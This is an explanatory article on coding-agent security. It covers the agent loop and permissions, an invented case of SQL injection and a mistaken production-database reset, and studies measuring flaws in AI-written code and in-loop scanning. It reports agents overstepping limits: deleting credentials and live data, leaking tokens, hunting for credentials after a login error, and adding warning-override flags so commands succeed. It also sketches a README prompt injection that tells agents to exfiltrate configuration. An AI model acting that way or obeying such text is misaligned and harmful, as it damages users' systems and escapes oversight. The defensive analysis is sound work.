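# Agentic development security: from checking AI-written code to limiting what coding agents can do

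## What a coding agent can do, and the two security questions it raises

Agentic development security means protecting software development that involves AI agents. Forrester, a research firm, introduced the name in April 2026. The field focuses on coding agents, which are AI models that work on software in a loop, choosing actions, running them and reading the results. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. Earlier programming assistants suggested code and left a person to decide what to do with it. A coding agent edits the files itself, runs the tests, installs the packages they need and, if its user allows it, pushes the result to a shared repository.

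### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, the harness, which carries out the model's requests and applies permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt for the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as editing a file, running a command or querying a service. The harness performs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and one user request can set off hundreds of rounds.

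Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent told to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result shapes the agent's next request, and nobody wrote the sequence in advance.

The loop itself is short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent built for teaching, whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks with five tools, which list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by returning a proposed change. None of the five runs an arbitrary command. With a tool that does, the same loop can do nearly anything the user can do at a keyboard. Most of the security problem therefore lies in the tools and the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents*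 (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that supplies constraints, feedback and control points. One common control point is the permission prompt, where the harness waits for a person to approve a tool call before running it.

Bolin points out that because tool calls change the machine, an agent's output includes the state of every system it touched as well as its closing message. A user who reads "I fixed the test" has read only part of the output.

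### What an agent can usually reach

The harness normally runs under the developer's own account, so the agent starts with the developer's own access. Anthropic puts no narrower limit on Claude Code's use of the terminal: any command the user could run, the agent can run too. On an ordinary development machine that takes in:

- files, meaning the project's source code and often much else that the account can read, such as private keys and saved settings;
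- the shell, which can start any installed program or delete a directory;
- the network, for fetching documentation and equally for sending data out;
- package registries, the public servers from which developers download other people's code, some of which runs as soon as it installs;
- cloud credentials, often tokens in a configuration file, which let any program that holds them change servers or databases elsewhere;
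- the build pipeline, which tests, packages and sometimes deploys whatever arrives in the repository, using credentials of its own.

Agents can also use MCP servers, programs that offer them tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* notes that agents use these servers to query databases, call other services and modify infrastructure.

Defaults vary between products. The University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach protected university data or authentication keys. Anthropic supplies a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit a program's access to files and the network, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by contrast, states that Codex has network access off by default and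 typically runs in a sandbox that confines the agent to its workspace. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers.

Some of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit. Anthropic says no such copy exists for actions on remote databases, outside services or deployments.

### One task, two bad endings

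Security work on coding agents addresses two questions: whether the code an agent produces is free of flaws an attacker could exploit, and which actions the agent is allowed to take while producing it. An invented but ordinary task shows how different these questions are.

A developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing test of a database migration, a file of commands that changes the structure of a database. This migration adds a required "region" column to the table of customers. The test applies the migration to a scratch database and fails because the customers already in the table have no region. The same machine holds a token for the production database, which is live and contains the real customers. The developer put the token in a configuration file months ago for a deployment and forgot about it.

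In the flawed-code run, the agent reads the error and adds a step that works out each customer's region from the postal address. To save the result, the new code pastes the address text straight into a database command. The test passes because the test data contains only ordinary addresses. But customers type their own addresses, and if one of them has entered a fragment of database code, the database can execute it when the shop applies the migration to the live system. This flaw is called SQL injection. The agent read project files, edited one and ran the tests, all of which the developer wanted.

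In the deleted-database run, the agent writes the same step correctly, passing each address as data that the database cannot mistake for a command. The test still fails because the earlier attempt left the scratch database half changed, so the agent runs the migration tool's reset command to start clean. In Prisma, a popular toolkit, such a command drops the database that the configuration file points to, creates an empty one with the same name and applies every migration again, according to Prisma's *reset* page. The test suite supplies the scratch database's address itself, but a command run outside the test suite takes the address from the configuration file. On this machine, that file points to production, so the reset deletes the live data. The test fails again, and the agent repeats the reset with the right address. The test then passes, and the agent hands over correct code.

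The example assumes a tool with few guards. Prisma's version 7 blocks a forced reset from any AI agent it detects until the user consents, and version 8 has no reset command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, explains that the older design failed so often with agents because the tools' error messages included the flag that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to get a command to succeed would add it. Madden also concedes that no database tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from connecting directly. The example resembles an incident in July 2026, in which an agent reportedly emptied a live database while repairing a schema (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026).

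### Why neither answer settles the other

The standard defence against the flawed-code run is to inspect the code. Static analysis searches source code, without running it, for flaws such as a database command assembled from pasted text. Dependency scanning checks a project's outside packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, which would matter here if the agent had installed an outdated package to parse the addresses. Related checks look for packages that do not belong in the project, because AWS warns that agents sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under such a name.

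Both correctly find nothing in the code from the run that deleted the database, because the reset was never part of that code. It was a command that ran once, and it had taken full effect before there was anything to scan.

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, would have saved the database. Repairing the test required only the project's files and the scratch database. Without the production token, the agent's mistaken reset would have failed at login. This is containment, a limit on what an agent can do that holds whatever the model outputs. But containment would not have prevented the harm in the flawed-code run. An agent in a sealed environment with no credentials can still write the injectable line, and the harm comes later, when the shop itself deploys the code.

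Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, similarly distinguishes what a model decides from what the system around it permits. Even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. The survey covers 39 papers and puts static analysis of agent-written code and the measurement of unrequested actions in separate categories, with one paper each. None of its access-control papers deals with unrequested actions.

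Tests of coding skill, like code scanners, can miss harmful actions an agent takes while completing a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked agents to tidy a directory of five files: two pieces of junk, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials. A benchmark that checks only whether the junk is gone would count those runs as successes. *SNARE* (2026) shows four pairings of agent and model on one harmless data-migration task, and all four leaked production credentials. Across the whole study, about one in five harmless tasks led to some unauthorised action. The researchers designed their scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so that figure does not estimate how often it happens in daily work.

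The two questions sometimes overlap. An agent that writes a script and then runs it has both produced code and taken an action. If the build pipeline automatically applies new migrations to production, the check on a migration's code is also the last check on what it will do to the live database.

### Three causes of harm

Knowing what went wrong does not yet tell anyone why. Three causes matter most.

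A coding mistake is an error in the software itself, like the pasted address. The agent stayed within its task but did part of it badly.

An overeager action is a harmful or unauthorised step that an agent takes while pursuing its user's task, with no attacker involved. Qu and colleagues define it formally. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let $R$ be a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as SSH keys and command history. Then an action $op$ is overeager when

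$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta_{write} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta_{read} \cap R \neq \emptyset\right)$$

An action is overeager under this definition if the request did not cover it and it either changed something or read something sensitive. Considering a bad step without taking it does not count. The definition leaves out the agent's reasons, which is useful because reasons differ. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes about what a command will affect. The reset of the production database was such a mistake, since the agent took one database for another. If the agent had instead met a login error and searched the machine for a working token, as one of Anthropic's own agents did, it would have been overeager in Anthropic's narrower sense. Both actions are overeager under the formal definition.

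The set $A$ is hard to specify because users rarely list what is off limits. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent went on to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the request covered the deletion, and any control that depends on working out what the user authorised is open to the same disagreement.

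In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a file, web page or tool result, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Suppose the migration test depends on an outside package whose README contains an instruction for AI agents to send the contents of the configuration file to a certain address "for validation". The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as the developer's request, where, according to AWS, language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. An injected instruction could lead the agent to leak a token, delete a database or add a deliberate flaw to the migration, so prompt injection can affect the safety of the code as well as the agent's actions.

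Anthropic lists another cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The cause matters when choosing a defence, because a filter that looks for hostile instructions would not stop the mistaken reset, which involved none. Blocking the action works whatever the cause, if the control recognises the action as dangerous or the agent lacks the access to perform it.

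### Two ways for a control to be wrong

Every control of this kind, whether it inspects code or tool calls, makes two types of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. Its miss rate, which Anthropic calls the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Tuning a control to reduce one rate usually raises the other.

The false-positive rate is a share of harmless items, and the miss rate is a share of harmful ones, which are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous, and a control has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. It stops 9 of the 10 dangerous calls, but also about 100 harmless ones. Roughly eleven of every twelve interruptions are therefore false alarms, and a developer may well switch the control off. How much the one missed call matters differs between the two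 runs. If a scanner misses the pasted address, a reviewer still has time to find it before release, but if a control misses the reset, the only remaining safeguard is a backup.

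## 2021 onward: measuring whether AI-written code is safe

GitHub released a preview of its programming assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next lines of a program as a developer typed, using a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Plenty of public code contains security flaws, and by August a group based mainly at New York University had counted how often Copilot reproduced them.

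### The first experiments

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested Copilot's code for weaknesses from that year's list of the 25 most dangerous, compiled by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. For each weakness they could test, the researchers wrote the openings of a few short programs, designed so that a naive completion could work and still be vulnerable. One opening generates three random decimal numbers, and Copilot had to add code to turn them into text. Its highest-ranked completion reserved 32 characters for each number, but a number of that type can need 48, so the program may write past the end of the memory it reserved.

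The researchers requested up to 25 completions from Copilot for each of 89 openings and discarded those that did not compile. They checked most of the remaining 1,689 programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and the rest by hand. About 40% were vulnerable. In the main part of the experiment, which used C and Python, Copilot's top-ranked completion was vulnerable for 24 of 54 openings. Results varied widely between openings. All 21 completions of a C program that lists a directory of the user's choice let that user inject a command, while none of the 18 completions of a check on web redirects had the flaw being tested for.

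Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a flaw was likely, so the 40% rate does not measure how often Copilot produced vulnerable code in everyday work. The rate is conservative in one respect, because they looked for only one weakness in each program and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. But they did not test whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit them, and no human programmers completed the same openings for comparison.

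Two user studies in 2022 tested how people code with AI assistants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave short security-related tasks to 47 participants, most of them students. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. The group with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. On a task to add a student to a database table, 12 of the 33 wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14. Participants with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure than the control group did. Those who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. On a task about confining file access to one directory, participants with secure answers gave the assistant an average trust score of 1.5, and those with insecure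 answers gave it 4.0.

The groups were small, and the statistical evidence is weaker than a reader of the abstract might think. After Perry and colleagues controlled for security training and programming experience, the effect across all tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found less to worry about. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Half the students had a Codex-based assistant. Three of the researchers then read every submission without knowing which group it came from, which took 66 person-hours. They had set a tolerance in advance: the assistant would count as acceptable if

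$$\mu_1 < 1.1\,\mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average number of severe flaws per line of code with the assistant and $\mu_0$ the average without it. For functions that compiled, the data met this standard (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed their tests, they narrowly did not (p = 0.06), although the measured average was lower in the assisted group in both cases.

Sandoval and colleagues chose 10% as their tolerance for extra security bugs with an assistant, and they did not measure an increase of that size. People often misreport this result. For example, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites it as showing 10% more security bugs with an assistant.

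The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Like Sandoval and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found no clear effect in C, which they tested with one task. The harm they found was in Python and JavaScript. Sandoval and colleagues also traced each flaw in the assisted group to its origin. The students had typed about 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model introduced flaws at roughly the same rate as the students.

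### Where the measurements stand in 2026

The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. In each task, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model receives a comment describing a function and writes the function, which it can do securely or insecurely. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw, and Veracode's own scanner judges the results. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that 45% of tasks ended in insecure code in the first round, which covered more than 100 models. The July 2026 figure, in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), is 44%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led that round with 68% of tasks secure, and six of the 11 models on the leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. In late October,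 Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) put Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the leaderboard and described progress as slow.

Veracode tests bare models. An agent can run its code, read the errors and try again, which might catch some flaws. DryRun Security, another security vendor, tested three agents in March 2026: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, each agent built a family allergy tracker and a multiplayer racing game from scratch, feature by feature. It submitted each feature as a pull request, a proposed set of changes, which the researchers scanned when it arrived. Of 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. Common mistakes included missing security components and faulty login logic.

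Newer academic benchmarks run AI-written code to test whether it both works and is secure. The most thorough so far is LSCBench, an October 2026 benchmark from a team largely at Alibaba. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took 150 vulnerabilities from existing software, removed the code around each one and asked an agent to write it again. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks of increasing size: fill in the missing functions, write the missing files, or rebuild a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the code must do but never mention security. Hidden tests then check the functions and replay a real attack against the running program.

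Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Their code both worked and withstood the attack on far fewer tasks, from 16.4% for the weakest agent to 25.1% for the best, which ran Claude Fable 5. One task was to write an import function for uploaded archives. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a parser that carries out instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same parser.

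Rashidi describes a similar result on SecureVibeBench, which has 105 C and C++ tasks from real open-source projects. The best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), from the same month as LSCBench, reports a very different result. In one run on 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, produced working and secure code 86.7% of the time.

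Researchers at Georgia Tech count known vulnerabilities in released software that they can trace to AI tools. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, they start from public security advisories, locate the faulty code, and search the project's history for the change that introduced it. They record a case if that change carries the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 advisories and listed 78 such vulnerabilities.

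The 0.17% obtained by dividing 78 by 46,831 means very little. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio, because the other cases are only those where the team could not detect AI involvement. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an AI agent with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but someone has removed most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

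### Why the rates differ so much

The studies do not measure the same quantity.

| Study | What it counts | Who or what decides | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | completions of openings that invite a flaw | CodeQL, or the researchers | about 40% vulnerable | none |
| Perry and colleagues | answers to short tasks | two human raters | fewer secure answers with AI on 4 of 5 tasks | 14 people without AI |
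| Sandoval and colleagues | severe flaws per line of C | three human readers | no more than 10% above the control group | 29 people without AI |
| Veracode | single functions | its own scanner | 44% insecure | none |
| DryRun Security, in Help Net Security | pull requests with at least one flaw | a scan of each request | 87% | none |
| Wu and colleagues | rebuilt parts of real projects | attacks on the running program | 75% to 84% fail on function or security | none |
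| Georgia Tech | published vulnerabilities with traces of AI | code history | 74 to 78 cases, no rate | none |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Sandoval and colleagues mention an early test in which Copilot solved HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises not specifically related to security. A scanner found flaws in around 2% of the solutions. In the same period, Pearce and colleagues found flaws in 40% of the programs Copilot completed from openings that invited a flaw.

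Veracode's results depend just as heavily on which flaws are tested. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models avoid SQL injection 83% of the time and weak encryption 87% of the time. They do much worse at avoiding cross-site scripting (15%), in which a web page runs code that an attacker typed into it, and log injection (12%), in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records.

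To build LSCBench, Wu and colleagues ranked most of their candidate vulnerabilities by difficulty and chose the hardest in each language. The amount of code required doesn't seem to make the tasks hard, since agents produced working, secure code at least as often when they had more to write. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the pattern of the surrounding code and so recreates the original flaw.

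Pearce and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021. They asked Copilot to complete code that checked whether a user was a moderator, and half of the 22 completions contained a hard-coded password or other credential. When the existing code already loaded its database credentials in the recommended way, only 1 in 22 did. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) measures how the security of the surrounding code changes what agents write. If the effect is large, an agent's flaw rate depends partly on the project it works on, and a company with an insecure code base should expect a higher rate than any benchmark average.

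Studies use different methods to decide whether code is vulnerable. A scanner compares code with known patterns, so it can flag a harmless line or miss an unfamiliar flaw. Sandoval and colleagues tried scanners on their students' programs but abandoned them because both kinds of error were too common. A study can instead attack the running program to see whether a particular attack works. A success is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a failure proves less because the program may have another flaw. The tests themselves also need checking. Experts working with Wu and colleagues rewrote all the security tests they had inherited after finding that many examined the text of the source code, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass if it contained the right comment.

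LSCBench's definition of failure is also disputable. Agents did best on memory errors, with 34.3% of attempts both working and secure, and worst on information exposure, with 0.7%. To avoid exposing information, an agent has to know which data the program must withhold, and this is never stated in the instructions. Wu and colleagues hold that a capable agent should work this out, as a careful developer would. That is reasonable for a password field but less clearly so for a customer's region or order history, where a human contractor with the same instructions might fail too.

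The unit of counting explains much of DryRun's 87%. If each function in a pull request has a probability $p$ of containing a flaw, independently of the others, then a request with $n$ functions has at least one flaw with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 7% and $n$ = 30, this comes to 89%. The same code can therefore have a modest flaw rate per function and an alarming one per pull request. Changing the unit can even reverse a finding. In Sandoval and colleagues' data, students with the assistant had fewer severe flaws per line than the control group but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09), because they wrote longer programs.

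A joint score counts only code that both works and is secure, so an agent that scores 25% may have written vulnerable code in less than 75% of its attempts, because some of the remaining code did not work. For GPT-5.6-Sol on LSCBench, 89.1% of tasks ended in working code and 24.7% in code that was also secure, so in about 64% the code worked but the attack succeeded. *MACGen* (2026), which uses two older benchmarks, computes its joint score over all attempts but its security score only over programs that compile, so the two percentages have different denominators.

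The rates also depend on what the user asks for. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one added sentence, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two others gained 16 or 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one. How often the code worked changed little. In the test of Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, a security instruction raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the joint score barely changed. Asking for security takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it still left the code for most LSCBench tasks insecure.

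### Flaws in code that people actually used

Laboratory tasks don't show how often such flaws appear in ordinary work. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) collected Copilot snippets from public repositories and checked them for every type of weakness instead of one chosen in advance. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets had security issues. This is between the 2% on HumanEval exercises and the 40% on program openings that make a flaw likely, though the comparison is rough because the languages differ.

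Checks of isolated snippets are likely to miss flaws that exist only in context. For example, a function that returns a customer's record looks fine alone but is a vulnerability if no other part of the program checks who is asking. DryRun's agents made this sort of mistake.

Nearly all of these counts leave out invented package names. An invented name is an ordinary bug that makes installation fail, but it becomes a security risk if an attacker registers the name. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* recounts how the security researcher Lanyado found assistants inventing package names and showed that developers install such packages once they exist. Unlike the malicious tools and skills that attackers later planted for agents, this risk starts with the model's own mistake. A scanner that looks for dangerous patterns has none to detect in a line that imports a package, and LSCBench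 cannot detect the error because its agents work offline with the project's dependencies already installed.

### Compared with what human programmers write

A flaw rate of 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score on the same tasks, which is unknown for most of the studies. Veracode and DryRun report no human results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the count on the Georgia Tech list rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The list contains only AI-linked cases, so the rise could reflect worse code, more AI code or more visible signatures.

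LSCBench's tasks come from places where the original developers left a vulnerability, so the original code, taken as a human baseline, fails every security test. An agent that secures a quarter of the tasks has avoided a quarter of the mistakes that got into the software. The 25% is therefore not evidence that agents are worse than people, though it doesn't show that they are safer, because the benchmark leaves out the places where people wrote secure code and an agent might not. The team's experts also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, so some of the agents' failures are copies of the developers' mistakes.

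The two controlled experiments of 2022 therefore remain the best direct comparisons, though they had 105 participants between them and used models that are now several generations old. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) also addressed the question explicitly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses a more current design, following pull requests from five agents after projects have accepted them and comparing them with human pull requests in the same repositories. This controls for the project but not for the difficulty of the work, since maintainers may give agents simpler jobs.

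### Whether newer models write safer code

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

Veracode has since reported almost no progress, with 55% of tasks secure in the first report and 56% in July 2026. That average is a poor measure of progress because it pools four rounds of testing, so results from old models keep it from changing much. Veracode also gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. No mixture of those two can average 56%, so the headline figure and the breakdown must cover different sets of results. Veracode's comparison by release date is a better guide. Between 2023 and spring 2026, the share of code with valid syntax rose from about 50% to 95%, while the share that passed the security scan stayed between 45% and 55%. The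 best scores have not risen steadily either. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 70% to 72% in an October 2025 update, while the top score the following summer was 68%, from GPT-5.5.

Although the average has stayed flat, models have become fairly reliable at avoiding flaws that have a standard remedy, such as the pasted address in the online shop's migration. In Perry and colleagues' 2022 study, more than a third of the people with an assistant left that kind of flaw in their code, while current models avoid it on five of every six of Veracode's tasks. Scores on cross-site scripting and log injection have hardly changed, which Veracode attributes to the need to follow a user's input through several parts of a program. LSCBench shows a similar split. Agents often include a bounds check without being told to, but almost never restrict which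 internal addresses a server may contact on a user's behalf, even after a reminder to be secure.

There is no comparable series for agents. Wu and colleagues tested only current models, including Qwen3.8-Max from August 2026, and did not run earlier generations through the same tasks. In their tests, agents left most hard flaws in place. Sonnet 5.5's 86.7% rate of secure code is also a single measurement, on a different and apparently much easier set of tasks.

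## Scanning code as the agent writes it: the first product response

Before coding agents, companies mostly ran code scanners in the build pipeline, after a developer had submitted a finished change. Vendors also offered scanners that run in the editor and flag a line soon after someone types it. For agents, vendors moved the check into the loop between the model and the harness. Semgrep, which sells a rule-based scanner, argues that pipeline checks come too late for AI-written code and that people can review only so much of it. Its Guardian product works with agents including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

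Scanning code as the agent writes it gives the model findings while the new function is still in its prompt. Findings from a pipeline scan arrive later, when the developer may have moved on or the agent's session may have ended.

### One cycle

Suppose the online shop's agent has Guardian installed. The agent writes the migration step that pastes a customer's address into a database command, and saves the file. Saving triggers a hook (a script that the harness runs at a fixed point), which sends the file to the scanner. A rule for SQL injection matches, and the scanner returns a short message. In a nearly identical example in Semgrep's *Automatically secure the code your agents ship*, the message is "User input reaches a database query without parameterization." The harness adds the message to the prompt, as it would a test result. The model returns an edit that passes the address as separate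 data. The hook runs the scan again, no rule matches, and the agent continues.

Semgrep also offers the scan as a tool on an MCP server, but then it runs only if the model calls the tool, whereas a hook runs the scan regardless of what the model outputs. Repair is less certain than the scan. The product page shows the flawed file as blocked, but according to Semgrep's documentation, Guardian returns its findings and the agent decides whether to rewrite the code. Semgrep tells customers to use Guardian alongside their pipeline scans, not instead of them.

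A check that runs on every saved file has to be fast. Semgrep reports that 95% of Guardian scans finish in under five seconds and that customers run more than three million a week. These vendor figures don't show how many flaws were removed. Semgrep suggests running only quick rules in the session and leaving heavier analysis, such as tracing a user's input across several files, to the pipeline. This split is awkward because current models already avoid most SQL injection but still do badly on cross-site scripting, which tends to need the slower analysis.

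### Rules or a second model

Claude Code Security, which Anthropic released as a preview on 20 February 2026, has a model read the codebase instead of matching it against rules. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), the model traces how data moves through the application and then tries to prove or disprove each of its findings. Developers see the remaining findings, rated for severity and confidence, and must approve any patch. Anthropic says its team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, but gives no count of false alarms. By August the product was called Claude Security, and Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it could use the stronger Mythos 5 model.

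OpenAI launched its Daybreak initiative on 11 May 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Its main tool, Codex Security, starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. It looks for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach the affected code, writes a patch and tests it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports more than 500,000 findings that the company's system automatically determined to be fixed, and 70,000 that human reviewers marked as fixed. Neither number measures how many findings were wrong.

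Both products can scan existing code, so they can work outside the agent's loop as well as inside it. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* says Anthropic's version runs separately from code generation for now, and cites GitHub Copilot's coding agent as proof that the same check can run during generation.

Independent tests support the vendors' claim that models find more. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found the largest share, ahead of four traditional scanners and five specialised tools built on language models. Rule-based scanners can miss nearly all flaws that have no recognisable pattern. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and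 Bandit, a free Python scanner, on the SecEvalPlus benchmark. The two scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

False alarms are a serious problem for both kinds of tool. Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings from 24 active open-source projects and classed 5,896 of them, about 92%, as false. That figure combines results from good and bad tools. The best tool for C and C++ had 9% false warnings, and the best for Java had 32%. Codex, one of the tools under test, did much of the labelling, and people checked samples. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found false-positive rates of 49% to 90% for agents running on openly available models. These agents also invented the locations of flaws.

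Rule-based scanners have accuracy problems too. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked 1,080 AI-written samples by hand and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but its verdicts on individual samples matched theirs only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, the same rate a tool would get by calling every sample secure.

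Rules do have the advantage of giving the same result each time they run on the same code, so a company can require a clean scan before accepting a change. A model's findings can vary between runs. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that an attacker can use prompt injection against a model that reviews untrusted code. Pattern-matching scanners avoid this attack because they don't follow instructions in the code they read.

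The difference in cost is large. Li and colleagues recorded bills of up to $1,248 for a single project and runs of up to 4,638 minutes, more than three days. Those extremes came from older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4, so they overstate the cost and time of a scan today. Semgrep says that relying only on models to check their own work is too slow and expensive at scale, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

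Cycode, another security vendor, sells a compromise. According to *Cycode adds Agentic Code Scanning to control AI model spend* (Daws, 2026), its Agentic Code Scanning, launched in September 2026, decides which AI or rule-based engine reviews code and at what cost. Any such router has to recognise cheaply which changes need the expensive engine, which is difficult because a function with a missing permission check can look ordinary.

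### Whether the feedback makes code safer

Lunghi and colleagues tested in-loop scanning directly and did not use the scanner to grade the results. Their harness ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep flagged a line, the harness deleted that line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue.

The most favourable benchmark was RiskyPy, 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, scanner feedback raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The secure share rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the working share fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Much of the gain may not require a scanner. When the same model criticised and rewrote its own code, 63.5% of programs were both working and secure, though it used about 11 times as many tokens. Two older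 Qwen2.5 models did not improve significantly on RiskyPy, and scanner feedback produced no significant gain for any model on the other two benchmarks.

A judge model assigns the security scores on RiskyPy, and security is hard to judge even for people. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33 of them.

The outcome depended heavily on what the fix required. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one is a local edit, and DeepSeek often did it without breaking anything. Other alerts require restructuring the surrounding code. For those, the Qwen models often removed the flagged pattern but left a program that no longer worked.

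Some alerts were wrong for the task. Applications in the BaxBench benchmark had to accept connections from outside their container, a setting that one Semgrep rule flags. The prompt told the models to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task, yet they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Without it, neither customers nor attackers can reach the server, so the share of DeepSeek's applications that the researchers could attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, and the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves the program intact.

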